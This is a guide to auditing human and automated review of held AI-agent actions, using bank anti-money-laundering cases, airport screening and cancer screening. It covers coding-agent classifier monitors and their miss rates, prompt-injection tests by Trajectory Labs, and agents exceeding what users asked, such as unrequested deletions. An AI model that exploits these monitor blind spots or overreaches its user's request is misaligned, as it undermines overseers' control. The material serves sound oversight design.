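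Yu and colleagues also suggest flagging long runs of approvals for a second look, but the length that triggers a flag has to reflect how rare harm is. With 1.8% of held actions harmful, a perfect reviewer who does 60 a day would approve every one of them about one day in three. From a given starting point, a perfect reviewer has a 1% chance of making about 250 approvals in a row. A run that long takes more than four days, and several harmful payments may have gone out by then. Reviewers could also break a run by refusing a harmless request.

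For retraining, reviewers could spend ten minutes at the start of each shift on copies of past actions, half of them harmful, and see the right answer after each decision. The experiments do not show how long the benefit would last in this kind of work, so the operator would have to measure it. With this retraining, a team of 16 reviewers would complete about 27 fewer reviews a day, increasing the existing shortfall from 58 to 85, so a team already behind would need more people before it could start.

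## Letting software close or release items

The 16 reviewers in the example fall another 58 actions behind each day, and hiring takes months. Software that released 58 held actions a day without human review would end the shortfall immediately. It would also look accurate, since nearly all held actions are harmless.

Overloaded queues therefore tend to acquire an automatic first reviewer, which can take several forms:

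| Form | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted list | Clears anything that involves a listed customer or supplier | The customer's behaviour changes but the entry stays |
| Suppression rule | Clears repeat items for a set period, as under U.S. Bank's 90-day rule | The repeat is riskier than the original |
| Scoring model | Clears items below a score | The score leaves out something important |
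| Language model | Reads the file and decides | The model accepts a weak explanation or invents a fact |

Overall accuracy is a poor test of any of them, because software that released every held action would be right 98.2% of the time. An operator needs to know the software's miss rate.

### Community Federal's alert software

Community Federal Savings Bank is a small bank in Queens, New York, with about $866 million in assets. It provides US dollar accounts for the money-transfer company Wise and issues a prepaid card for the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*. Its payment processing business has grown rapidly since 2020.

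In a consent order signed in April 2026, the OCC found faults at two stages of the bank's monitoring. The software that raised alerts used filters and thresholds that did not fit the payment business or its international exposure. A second system then sorted the alerts and, because of faults in its "logic, data, and methodology", closed alerts that it should have passed on for further review. The order says only that this system closed "a very high percentage" of all alerts. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the OCC did not fine it.

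The percentage of alerts a system closes does not show whether it closes the right ones. Large US banks file about 4 SARs per 100 alerts, so a perfect system might close more than 90% of them, but a faulty one could close the same percentage, including every suspicious alert. The OCC's finding is serious because some of the closed alerts needed review, though the order does not give the number.

Faults at successive stages also compound. If the first system flags 80% of suspicious activity and the second passes on 80% of those alerts, staff see only 64% of the suspicious activity. If they recognise 70% of what they see, the bank catches about 45%. Each stage might look acceptable when tested separately. At Community Federal, the internal auditor did not identify the programme's weaknesses and left high-risk areas out of the audit.

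The bank must hire a consultant to look for suspicious activity that it failed to report. American Banker interprets this look-back as including alerts that the software closed. The order does not mention those alerts specifically, though a review that left them out would miss an obvious place to look. If the bank rejects a recommendation to file a report, the consultant's written report must list the case and the bank's reasons.

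### Trusted lists at Rabobank and Habib Bank

Rabobank, National Association, the Californian subsidiary of a Dutch bank, had too few people to review its alerts. For parts of 2011, three analysts handled about 2,300 alerts a month, according to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2018). That is roughly 37 per analyst each working day. The manager in charge told staff to clear alerts at a daily rate he knew left no time for adequate investigation.

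To meet these targets, the bank adopted policies including a "Verified List" of customers whose transactions staff did not have to review further, even if they raised an alert or the customer's activity had changed dramatically, according to the Department of Justice's *Bank Pleads Guilty, Pays Historic Penalty for Concealing Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2018). Managers told staff to add accounts to the list aggressively, and it grew from fewer than ten customers in 2009 to more than 1,000 in 2012.

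As a result, high-risk customers carried out at least $100 million in suspicious transactions without the bank reporting them or closing the accounts in time. One of these customers was among the largest depositors at a branch two blocks from the Mexican border. The bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct an OCC examination and forfeited about $369 million.

People applied Rabobank's list, but the effect was the same as automatic closing because nobody examined the alerts. Rabobank admitted that it created the list to meet unrealistic targets. That admission documents a link between targets and lack of review that is missing from the evidence on daily targets at other banks.

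The New York branch of Habib Bank, Pakistan's largest bank, used a "good guy" list of supposedly low-risk customers, according to Clifford Chance's *Habib Bank to pay $225m fine and close its New York branch* (2017). New York's financial regulator alleged that 154 terms on the list were identical to entries on the US sanctions list. The branch therefore failed to screen more than 4,000 transactions worth over $250 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *New York DFS Pursues $630 Million Fine Against Bank* (2017). The regulator also alleged that the branch had closed 855 alerts as a batch without proper review. Habib settled for $225 million and agreed to give up its New York licence.

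Banks have a legitimate use for such lists, because a customer who shares a name with a sanctioned person would otherwise trigger an alert with every payment. But an entry that contains only the name also exempts the sanctioned person. Habib could have found the 154 matches in seconds by using a computer to compare its list with the sanctions list.

An agent's operator can make the same mistake with suppliers. If the operator exempts Harlow Crates by name alone, the software will release a payment to the fraudulent account ending in 4417, which it would hold if the exemption also required the account ending in 2093. The operator should also track how many held actions the software releases because of each list, and have someone outside the review team approve additions. If a list grows a hundredfold in three years, as Rabobank's did, the operator should be able to explain why.

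### How well models review bank alerts

Banks tried scoring models before they tried language models. A model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB in 2020 cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases, according to a research review, *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025). If both figures describe the same setting, the model would have missed a fifth of the suspicious cases, much better than the roughly half that the bank would have missed by skipping half the reviews at random.

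*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) compared language models with older methods on artificial bank data. One version gave a language model only a summary of the alert and the transactions. A second also retrieved customer records, bank policies and similar past cases, and required the model to cite them. In the full system, software also checked the model's reasons by changing or removing a key fact to see whether the recommendation changed as it should.

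The table converts their results into what would happen for every 100 suspicious alerts:

| Method | Suspicious alerts passed on | Suspicious alerts missed | Harmless alerts also passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 78 | 22 | 355 |
| Scoring model using account data | 66 | 34 | 91 |
| Scoring model using links between accounts | 71 | 29 | 83 |
| Language model alone | 60 | 40 | 134 |
| Language model with records | 73 | 27 | 76 |
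| Full system | 75 | 25 | 67 |

The language model alone missed the most suspicious alerts, and the full system still missed a quarter of them. The simple rules caught three more than the full system but sent reviewers about 289 more harmless ones. By this measure, the rules are better only if a miss is at least 96 times as bad as a false alert. For the $40,000 payment and $5 review in the earlier example, a miss is 8,000 times as costly, so the rules are better. For a small refund, the full system would be better.

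These miss rates may not carry over to a real bank. The main data set imitates the Spar Nord alerts mentioned earlier, so a model can score well by copying the decisions of the bank's staff, including their mistakes.

The study also gives a reason to distrust the model's written explanations. When the language model worked alone, 38% of its citations pointed to evidence that did not exist, compared with 2% for the full system. Fixed code can check that a cited record exists and that the amounts match, but it is harder to check whether the record supports the conclusion.

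Language models seem to do better on narrower questions. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a US Federal Reserve staff study, tested whether models could tell if two similar names or addresses were the same. Compared with the best conventional software, the models produced 92% fewer false matches and detected 11% more true ones. The test used 2,756 pairs, many of them near matches written with the help of another language model, and it covered organisations but not individuals. The models were more than 10,000 times slower than the software, but sending them only the uncertain pairs cut the running time by 45% without reducing accuracy.

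Whether two names match is a narrow question with a right answer that someone can check, unlike many judgments about whether a customer's deposits are suspicious. An operator of agents could start with similarly narrow questions, such as whether an invoice and a delivery record describe the same goods.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a system in live use that leaves the decision to people. A language model writes an explanation of each alert about a possible money mule. Analysts confirmed about 269 of the new system's 302 alerts a month, compared with about 129 of 211 under the old rules, so the share confirmed did not rise merely because the system raised fewer alerts. But the analysts had read the model's case for suspicion before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree. The results do not include a miss rate.

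The OCC's order on Community Federal would cover a language model that did the same job, although it does not mention language models. The bank must have controls to ensure that its monitoring works as intended, including when it starts a new product or line of business, and must promptly report and fix faults. Financial Services Perspectives, a law firm's blog, advises banks to validate their models and test their thresholds regularly, particularly when they add products or customers. This advice is a lawyer's reading of the order. The OCC set no maximum miss rate.

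### Automatic reviewers for coding agents

Developers of coding agents have published more about their automatic reviewers than most banks have about theirs. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

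Such a high approval rate is not enough to show that many users approve by reflex, which is how Anthropic interprets it. A perfect reviewer in the running example would approve 98.2% of held actions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they don't approve everything, but people reject plans for many reasons besides safety.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, itself a Claude model, decides on most of the actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. A quick first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check reasons about the flagged actions. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session,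 Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 actions from its employees' work. The first check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. But the second check also cleared some dangerous actions that the first had caught. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few actions, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

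In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. A general request to tidy something up, for example, does not authorise every deletion that might help. An operator can reduce this ambiguity by recording exactly which actions and limits an employee has approved.

If these rates held for payments and deletions, the queue in the running example would be shorter. Out of 100,000 actions a day, the classifier would flag about 400 harmless ones and 16 or 17 of the 20 harmful ones. Seven reviewers could check all the flagged actions. The original hold rule catches 18 of the harmful actions, but checking the 1,018 actions it stops takes at least 17 reviewers.

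Other tests give very different miss rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. Anthropic says it used some of the results to improve the classifier, whose miss rate on all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in a separate test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations. Many of the risky actions in that test never reached the classifier. An operator should therefore measure misses across the whole system, including actions exempt from checking, and use examples from its own work.

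OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned a test in which an outside company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time against an OpenAI model with full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review on. The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode, when 0.09% succeeded. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts against each Claude model succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards, so its current rate may differ.

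### Comparing software with a tired reviewer

The best evidence that software can review an agent's actions better than a person comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each tester did coding work with an agent, and at some point the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate did not change with session length.

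The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. They also saw only the prompts, whereas a queue reviewer may have a full file and training in what to look for. Anthropic was also testing a product it sells. Still, the gap is so large that testers several times as careful would have done worse than the classifier.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

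A fairer comparison for a queue would use trained reviewers. Anthropic's results include no such test, but the radiologists in the earlier study missed 30% of cancers when cancer was rare. If reviewers likewise stopped 70% of the 18 harmful actions held each day, they would stop 12.6 on average. If software released 500 of the 1,018 held actions, including one harmful one, the reviewers would have about twice as long for each of the remaining 518, of which 17 are harmful. They would stop more harmful actions than before if the extra time raised their detection rate above about 74%. That seems achievable, though the operator would have to check that the rate does rise that far.

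Software is also faster to test than human reviewers. Running it on 1,000 test items might take minutes, while reviewers would need 100 hours at six minutes per item. The operator can therefore retest the software after every change.

However, software can repeat one mistake many times. Suppose an agent makes the same error in ten payments, and a different person reviews each one, with an independent 70% chance of noticing the error. Someone will almost certainly stop at least one payment and can warn the others. Software that clears the first payment will probably clear all ten. Software and human reviewers can therefore carry very different risks even if their average miss rates are the same, so the operator should limit the total value that software can release in a day.

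The argument for letting software decide is strongest where people would otherwise glance hurriedly at a bare approval prompt or review nothing at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts switched off. The argument is much weaker for rare actions that could cause great damage, where a careful person with a good case file may do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a company runs on.

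### When the agent and the reviewer make the same mistake

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 of 100 harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about one harmful action will get past both, but if they miss the same 10, the second review adds nothing.

An automatic reviewer built on the same model as the agent, or a similar one, is more likely to make the same mistakes. If the agent misreads "close the old accounts" to mean deleting them, a reviewer with similar training may do the same and approve the deletion. Auto mode hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer, which keeps the agent from passing on its reasoning, but both models can still make the same mistake independently.

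Anthropic's early results are consistent with this problem but do not prove it. The classifier missed 17% of the agent's 52 real mistakes, but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. Shared errors could explain part of the gap, but the real mistakes may also have been harder to judge, and 52 is a small sample.

People and software can miss the same things. In the experiment with paid testers, people refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). If a person had checked everything the classifier let through, the combined miss rate would have fallen only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Multiplying the classifier's miss rate by the testers' would have predicted 9.5%.

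An operator can measure how much two reviewers' errors overlap by giving both the same harmful test actions and counting those that both miss. A model from a different developer is worth trying, though models trained on similar material may still share errors. Fixed checks, such as comparing account numbers, fail in different ways from models because a convincing email cannot change their result.

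### Conditions for automatic release

An operator should allow automatic release only for a defined class of actions, such as payments of at most $500, for an order that an employee has approved, to an account the company has already verified. Fixed code can check all of these facts in the company's records. "Low-risk payments" would be too vague, because the software would have to decide which payments qualify.

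The operator then needs the software's miss rate for that class, which is the share of harmful payments it would release. For a month, the software can record what it would have done while people continue to decide without seeing its answers. When the software and the reviewer disagree, a second person decides which was right. If 300 such payments are held each day and 0.5% are harmful, 21 working days will include about 32 harmful ones. If the software would have released two of them, its measured miss rate is about 6%. With so few harmful payments, the true rate could be as high as 21%, so the operator should also test the software on copies of past harmful payments. The month's result also leaves out any harmful payment that both the software and the reviewer would have released.

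A rough estimate of the miss rate may be enough when the possible loss is small. At a 6% miss rate, the software would release about one harmful payment every 11 days, at an average cost of at most $47 a day. Even at 21%, the cost would be about $158 a day. Automatic release saves the operator $1,500 a day in reviews, so it is worthwhile even if reviewers would have caught every harmful payment. If the payments were for $40,000, a 6% miss rate would cost about $3,750 a day, and people should keep reviewing them.

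After launch, the software should still send reviewers a random share of the payments it would have released. At 5%, that is 15 a day. Like the samples of low-scoring actions described earlier, these payments should be held until a reviewer decides, and reviewers should not know which payments are in the sample. Whether 15 a day is enough depends on how rare harm is.

Finally, permission to release automatically should expire on a set date, perhaps after six months, unless the software passes a new test. As with below-threshold tests, a change to the agent should trigger an earlier test, and so should a new model for the automatic reviewer or sharp growth in the number of payments in the class. Community Federal's payment business changed greatly as it grew after 2020, so a test from before then would have provided little evidence about its later alerts.

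If the permission expires, people will have to review the 300 payments a day again, which takes five reviewers. An operator who has moved all five to other work will be under pressure to renew the permission without a test, so some of the five should stay trained and available.

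## Auditing the quality of review

An operator cannot tell from the number of refusals how many harmful actions reviewers let through. Suppose the reviewers in the running example refuse 12 of the 18 harmful actions they receive each day and release the other 6 along with 1,000 harmless ones. The records would show 12 refusals and 1,006 releases, the same as if only 12 of the actions had been harmful and the reviewers had refused them all. To find the other 6, someone has to audit the decisions. The five main ways to do this range from reading the files to tracing a harm back to the decision that allowed it.

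### Checking files for completeness

The simplest audit checks that each file contains the employee's request, the evidence, a specific reason, and the reviewer's name and the time. Software can do most of this for all 1,018 files a day, flagging blank fields, identical reasons, and decisions made before the reviewer opened a required record.

A complete file lets someone else follow the decision, but the decision may still be wrong. A reviewer of the Harlow payment could have correctly written that the quote, the delivery record and the invoice all agreed on $40,000, and the money would still have gone to the wrong account. A sound decision can also have a poor file, which is one reason the failure rates in Coinbase's quality checks are hard to interpret.

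Reid and colleagues suggest a more demanding check. The auditor gives a finished piece of work to a reviewer who did not handle it and asks what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have stepped in. The auditor then measures how accurate the answers are and how long they took. If the second reviewer needs 40 minutes to understand a file that the first approved in six, the first reviewer probably did not understand it.

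### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person decides the same item without knowing the first decision. Breast cancer screening has used this method on a large scale. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 mammograms, the first readers' decisions led to 616 cancers being detected, and the second readers' decisions led to 82 more. The first readers had therefore missed at least 12% of the detectable cancers. The second readers also recalled another 612 women for tests, or seven to eight for each extra cancer.

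Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second seems to affect how often they agree, though perhaps only when the first has flagged a problem. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, second readers agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader had found nothing, seeing the decision made no difference. Most screening centres either always or never hid the decision, so other differences between centres may explain part of the result. A Dutch study cited in the paper found that screening detected 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first decision and 76% when they could, but hiding it also led to more biopsies on healthy women.

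An operator should hide the first reviewer's decision and notes from the second reviewer, and audit refused actions along with released ones. If the audit covers only released actions, the second reviewer will know that a colleague approved all of them, and the audit will never find a wrong refusal.

### How many decisions to check

Suppose a second reviewer checks 50 randomly chosen releases a day, which takes five hours. On 74% of days the sample contains none of the 6 harmful actions released that day, so a clean sample is weak evidence that review is working. Over 21 working days, the 1,050 checks should find about 6 harmful actions. The auditor could then conclude only that reviewers miss between 2 and 13 a day. Since reviewers also catch 12 a day, their detection rate could be from 49% to 85%.

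Even if 300 checks found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, reviewers would release about 10 harmful actions a day, more than half of the harmful actions that reach them.

The auditor can find more errors by checking risky releases more often. Suppose 4 of the 6 harmful releases are among the 200 with the highest risk scores:

| 50 checks a day | Days with nothing found | Harmful releases found in 21 days | Can it estimate the total missed? |
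|---|---|---|---|
| All chosen at random | 74% | About 6 | Yes, roughly |
| 40 from the riskiest 200, 10 from the rest | 40% | About 17 | Yes, after weighting |
| All from the riskiest 200 | 31% | About 21 | No |

In the second row, the auditor checks one in five of the risky releases and about one in 81 of the others, so each error found represents 5 errors in the first group and about 81 in the second. An auditor who didn't weight the errors this way would report that 1.6% of releases were harmful, when the true figure is 0.6%. Even the weighted estimate is unsteady, because in about 60% of months the checks on less risky releases would find no errors, and the estimate would be about 4 missed actions a day instead of 6.

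These figures assume that the second reviewer recognises every harmful action, which is optimistic. Harmful actions are only a third as common among releases as in the original queue, and people miss a larger share of targets when those targets are rarer. If second reviewers also catch only two in three harmful actions, the random checks would find 4 harmful releases a month instead of 6.

Auditors can also use two blind reviews of the same items to estimate how many harmful actions both reviewers missed. Suppose that for a month, a tenth of the queue gets two reviews. The first reviewers stop 25 harmful actions and the second reviewers stop 24, including 16 that the first also stopped. The first reviewers therefore caught two-thirds of the harmful actions that the second reviewers found. If they caught two-thirds of all the harmful actions, there were about 38. Together the two groups found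 33, so about 5 got past both.

This calculation works only if the two groups make unrelated mistakes. If neither compares account numbers, both will miss every payment like Harlow's, and the estimate will be too low.

### Seeded items at airports

A seeded item avoids much of this uncertainty because the auditor already knows the right answer. Airports have used the method widely. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and records whether the security officer notices it.

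*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. About 3% of bags contained one. The officers knew they were being monitored, and the system told them at once whether they had found a fake.

The study measured how many fake threats each officer had to see before the scores were *reliable*. Reliability is the share of the variation in officers' scores that comes from differences in ability rather than luck in which images they saw. Averaged over the four years, each officer had to see 125 fake threats for a reliability of 0.7 and 214 for 0.8. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the officer. Such consequences are common because EU rules require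 officers who fall below a minimum score to retrain.

A reviewer of held actions who sees two seeded items a day would need about five months to reach 214. The operator can score a whole team much faster. With 20 reviewers, it could seed 60 items in two days. If the team catches 40, its detection rate is 67%, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 77%. This interval is narrower than the one from the random checks, and the test takes 6 hours of review time instead of 105. The operator also has to prepare the items, and the result applies only to the kinds of harm in those items.

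Seeded items can also show when reviewers tire, which Turan had to assume when modelling fatigue. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study of airport data in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high, by 2% at first and then more steeply. Reviewing agents' actions is slower work, so an operator would have to plot reviewers' results on these items by hour of the shift to see when they tire.

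The operator should also seed some unusual but harmless actions, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score. The airport system added only threats, so it could not properly measure false alarms.

Seeding forty harmful test items a day would also raise the share of harmful items in the queue from 1.8% to about 5.5%, which may make reviewers more alert. Airports use fake threats partly for this reason. But the measured detection rate may then hold only while the seeding continues.

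### How reviewers recognise a test

The same airport also ran covert tests, sending people through security with real prohibited items. Officers found 79% of these items, a lower rate than for the fake ones. But officers whose seeded scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test, equivalent to a rise from 79% to about 85% for an average officer. Seeded scores are therefore useful for comparing people or periods, but they probably overstate how much real harm a team would catch.

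One reason is that some of the fake threats look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 images and judged 34% unrealistic in some way. A bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The officers judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those showing a bag.

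The easy hiding places distorted the scores far more than the visual flaws did. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimated that badly aligned objects raised the detection rate by only about one percentage point, while leaving out the images with simple, uncluttered bags lowered it by about ten. An operator should therefore worry most about whether a seeded fraud is as well hidden as a real one. A payment to "Test Supplier Ltd" is a poor test because it looks fake, but a perfectly formatted payment of ten times the invoice amount is also a poor test because it is too easy to catch.

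Reviewers can also learn the test items. Officers' detection scores at the airport rose over the four years until most were similarly high, and Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. The number of fake threats needed for scores with a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

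A crime laboratory in Houston had more trouble with realism, because its analysts handle each item at length. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that the laboratory's quality staff submitted 973 fake cases between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised 51 as tests. The clues were often outside the evidence itself:

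- The handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer's.
- Several cases had consecutive numbers and arrived together.
- Two analysts who sat near each other received parts of the same drug sample.
- Fingerprints on a crowbar were in places where nobody would normally hold one.
- The record of who had handled an item included the quality staff.

The laboratory gave analysts a gift card for each test they correctly identified and charged them $1 for a wrong guess. Analysts had to explain how they had recognized the test, and the quality staff used their answers to improve later tests. The staff also began using real drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy.

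An operator of agents could similarly build seeded items from past harmful actions, changing the names, dates and amounts. The supporting records have to match in every system the reviewer can open, and colleagues should get different items. If reviewers report suspected tests, the auditor can exclude those items from the score. For example, if reviewers recognised 10 of the 40 seeded items they caught as tests, their detection rate on the remaining 50 seeded items would be 30 out of 50, or 60%, rather than the original 67%.

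Reviewers should refuse a suspicious action before reporting that it looks like a test, because some real frauds will look like tests too.

All 901 completed test cases in Houston met the laboratory's standard for a satisfactory result. This could mean excellent work or easy tests, and the standard was sometimes lenient. A fingerprint case could pass even if it yielded no prints, as long as the analyst had used the right procedure. The answer key can also be wrong. In one case, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, because the quality staff had contaminated it. An operator should have two experts solve each seeded test item before it enters the queue.

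### Keeping a seeded action from running

In 2010, Slovak police tested sniffer dogs at an airport by hiding plastic explosives in a passenger's luggage without his knowledge. According to The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*, a dog found them, but its handler removed one of the two batches, went to another job and forgot the second. The passenger flew home to Dublin with the remaining explosives. A warning went to the airline's baggage handlers, who said it did not describe an emergency, and the airport authority said it received nothing. Three days later, Irish police raided the man's flat and arrested him.

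The explosives had no detonator, but the test still depended on one person remembering to remove them from a real bag. An agent queue can have the same fault if a seeded payment is a working payment that someone plans to cancel. A seeded item should be a display copy with no connection to the payment system. When a reviewer releases it, the application should only record the answer.

The harness could check every released action against a list of test items just before running it. A second safeguard should work even if that check fails. For example, the fake supplier's account could be one that the payment system always rejects. The operator should test both safeguards separately before the first reviewer sees a test item.

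Refusals can cause trouble too, because a reviewer who spots a fake fraud might call a real supplier, block its account or warn the bank. The application should therefore reveal the test as soon as the reviewer decides, and someone should be ready to answer any calls made before then. Houston's quality staff tell the police officers whose names they use, so that an officer who gets a question does not give the test away. They also keep fake fingerprints and DNA out of the national databases. An agent's operator should likewise keep test items out of the accounts, the yield figures and any data used to train the hold rule.

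### Look-backs

A look-back makes sense when an audit has found a specific fault, such as a careless reviewer or a defective rule for automatic release. It covers real decisions, so it can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to include in seeded test cases. Its main weakness is hindsight, because people who expect to find mistakes find more of them.

*Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading the results of a blind re-review can be. Five radiologists re-examined old images without knowing which women had later had cancer. At least two of them marked something in 43% of the images from women whose cancer appeared at the next screening and in 48% of the images from women who stayed healthy, so the 43% can't be taken as the rate of missed cancers. The threshold was low, since even a mark of "probably benign"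 counted. When the radiologists later discussed the cancer cases together, knowing the outcomes, they judged that the first readers had missed 19%.

An auditor checking a suspect reviewer's decisions should mix them with comparable decisions from reviewers who are not under suspicion. Suppose second reviewers object to 24 of 200 releases by the suspect reviewer. If they also object to 20 of 200 releases by the others, the suspect reviewer may be no worse than the rest. If they object to only 6 of those 200, there is a real problem.

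Look-backs are also expensive. U.S. Bank's covered 1.7 billion transactions in ordinary deposit accounts, according to FinCEN. No one could read that many, so people investigated only the roughly 24,000 alerts the look-back generated, and anything those alerts missed stayed hidden. Some of the bank's missed work was easier to find, because its own employees had reported suspicious money transfers on forms that nobody in the anti-money-laundering department investigated. A consultant who sampled these forms concluded that the bank had failed to file about 77 SARs between June 2009 and December 2011.

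The auditor should start with the held actions that the company can still reverse. Re-examining the 1,260 decisions one reviewer makes in a month takes another reviewer 21 days, and by the end the bank will no longer be able to recall some payments it could have recalled earlier.

### Tracing harm back to a decision

The last method starts with a known harm and works backward to the decision that allowed it. There are four main possibilities, and each calls for a different repair:

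- The hold rule never stopped the action, so the rule or its threshold needs work.
- Software released it, so the conditions for automatic release were too loose.
- A reviewer released it, but the file did not contain the warning sign.
- A reviewer released it although the warning sign was in the file.

Only the last is clearly a failure of review, and cancer screening suggests it may not be the most common. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, reviewed studies of cancers that appeared between a clear screening and the next appointment. Experts who re-examined the earlier images judged that the original readers had missed about 20% to 25% of these cancers. Most of the others had not been visible. To make the same judgement fairly, an auditor needs the file as it stood when the reviewer decided, without the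 complaint that came later.

This tracing depends on good logs. Reid and colleagues recommend recording every agent's actions and handoffs, and giving each running copy of an agent its own identity. They also warn that some harms result from many individually reasonable actions, with no single decisive step. In those cases, blaming whoever approved the last action would be unfair and wouldn't fix the problem.

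Tracing cannot find harms that nobody notices, and it finds others late. In most programmes that screen women for cancer every two years, more of the cancers that appeared between screenings did so in the second year than in the first. An operator who compares harmful releases from January and June should allow the same amount of time for each month's harms to come to light. Otherwise June will look better because its harms have had less time to appear.

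### When experts disagree

All these methods need someone to say what the right decision was, and experts may not agree. The five radiologists each marked between 18% and 57% of the same 91 images from women later found to have cancer. In Turan's 2026 test, the three simulated reviewers agreed only moderately on 125 agent actions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52.

*Kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each release 70 of 100 actions and refuse 30, and they make the same decision on 80. If they had decided at random in those proportions, they would both release 49% of the actions and both refuse 9%, and so agree on 58%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

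kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Fleiss' version extends this to three or more reviewers by averaging over every pair.

Percentage agreement can be very misleading when harm is rare. Suppose two reviewers each refuse 18 of the 1,018 held actions, but only 9 of those refusals overlap. They agree on 98% of the actions, although each approves half of the actions the other refuses. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.49.

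Turan's average combines pairs of reviewers with different levels of agreement. The cautious reviewer and the compliance-strict one agreed fairly well, at 0.71, while the pragmatic one agreed with them at only 0.42 and 0.47. The reviewers differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. The majority view matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time, so an auditor who treated those labels as correct would have marked the majority wrong on 26% of the actions.

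An auditor can deal with disagreement by having three experienced people judge each sampled item separately and recording their answers before they discuss it. In Houston, 8 of 40 blind second examinations of firearms evidence led to a discussion because the two examiners had reached different conclusions, and they settled all 8 without a third examiner. The original answers are still worth keeping because a junior person may defer to a senior one in discussion.

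Reviewers' accuracy scores should count only the items on which all three experts agreed. The auditor has to report how many items this leaves out, since the subtlest harms are likely to be among them. The disputed items should go to whoever is responsible for the risk, and that person's answer can become a written rule. Asking factual questions separately also helps, because experts who may differ on whether a new supplier is too risky should still agree on whether its account number matches the quote.

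### The second signature at U.S. Bank

An audit is worth little if the person responsible for the work also does the checking. In 2008 the OCC found that U.S. Bank had not properly *validated* its SearchSpace monitoring software, which means testing whether it worked as intended. By 2010 the bank had validated the software, but the OCC found that the validator was not independent, because their main job concerned the same system. The OCC recommended an independent validation, which the bank did not carry out at the time.

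Instead, according to FinCEN, the manager of SearchSpace kept writing the validations into 2013 and asked another employee to sign them. The manager told this second signatory that his signature was "not making any representation that [he was] validating anything". The signatory read the document, did no testing, and signed to say that it made sense and that he believed it was accurate. The manager told him that a regulator might one day force the bank to hire outside auditors, at a cost of at least "tens of thousands", but that until then "you are sufficient".

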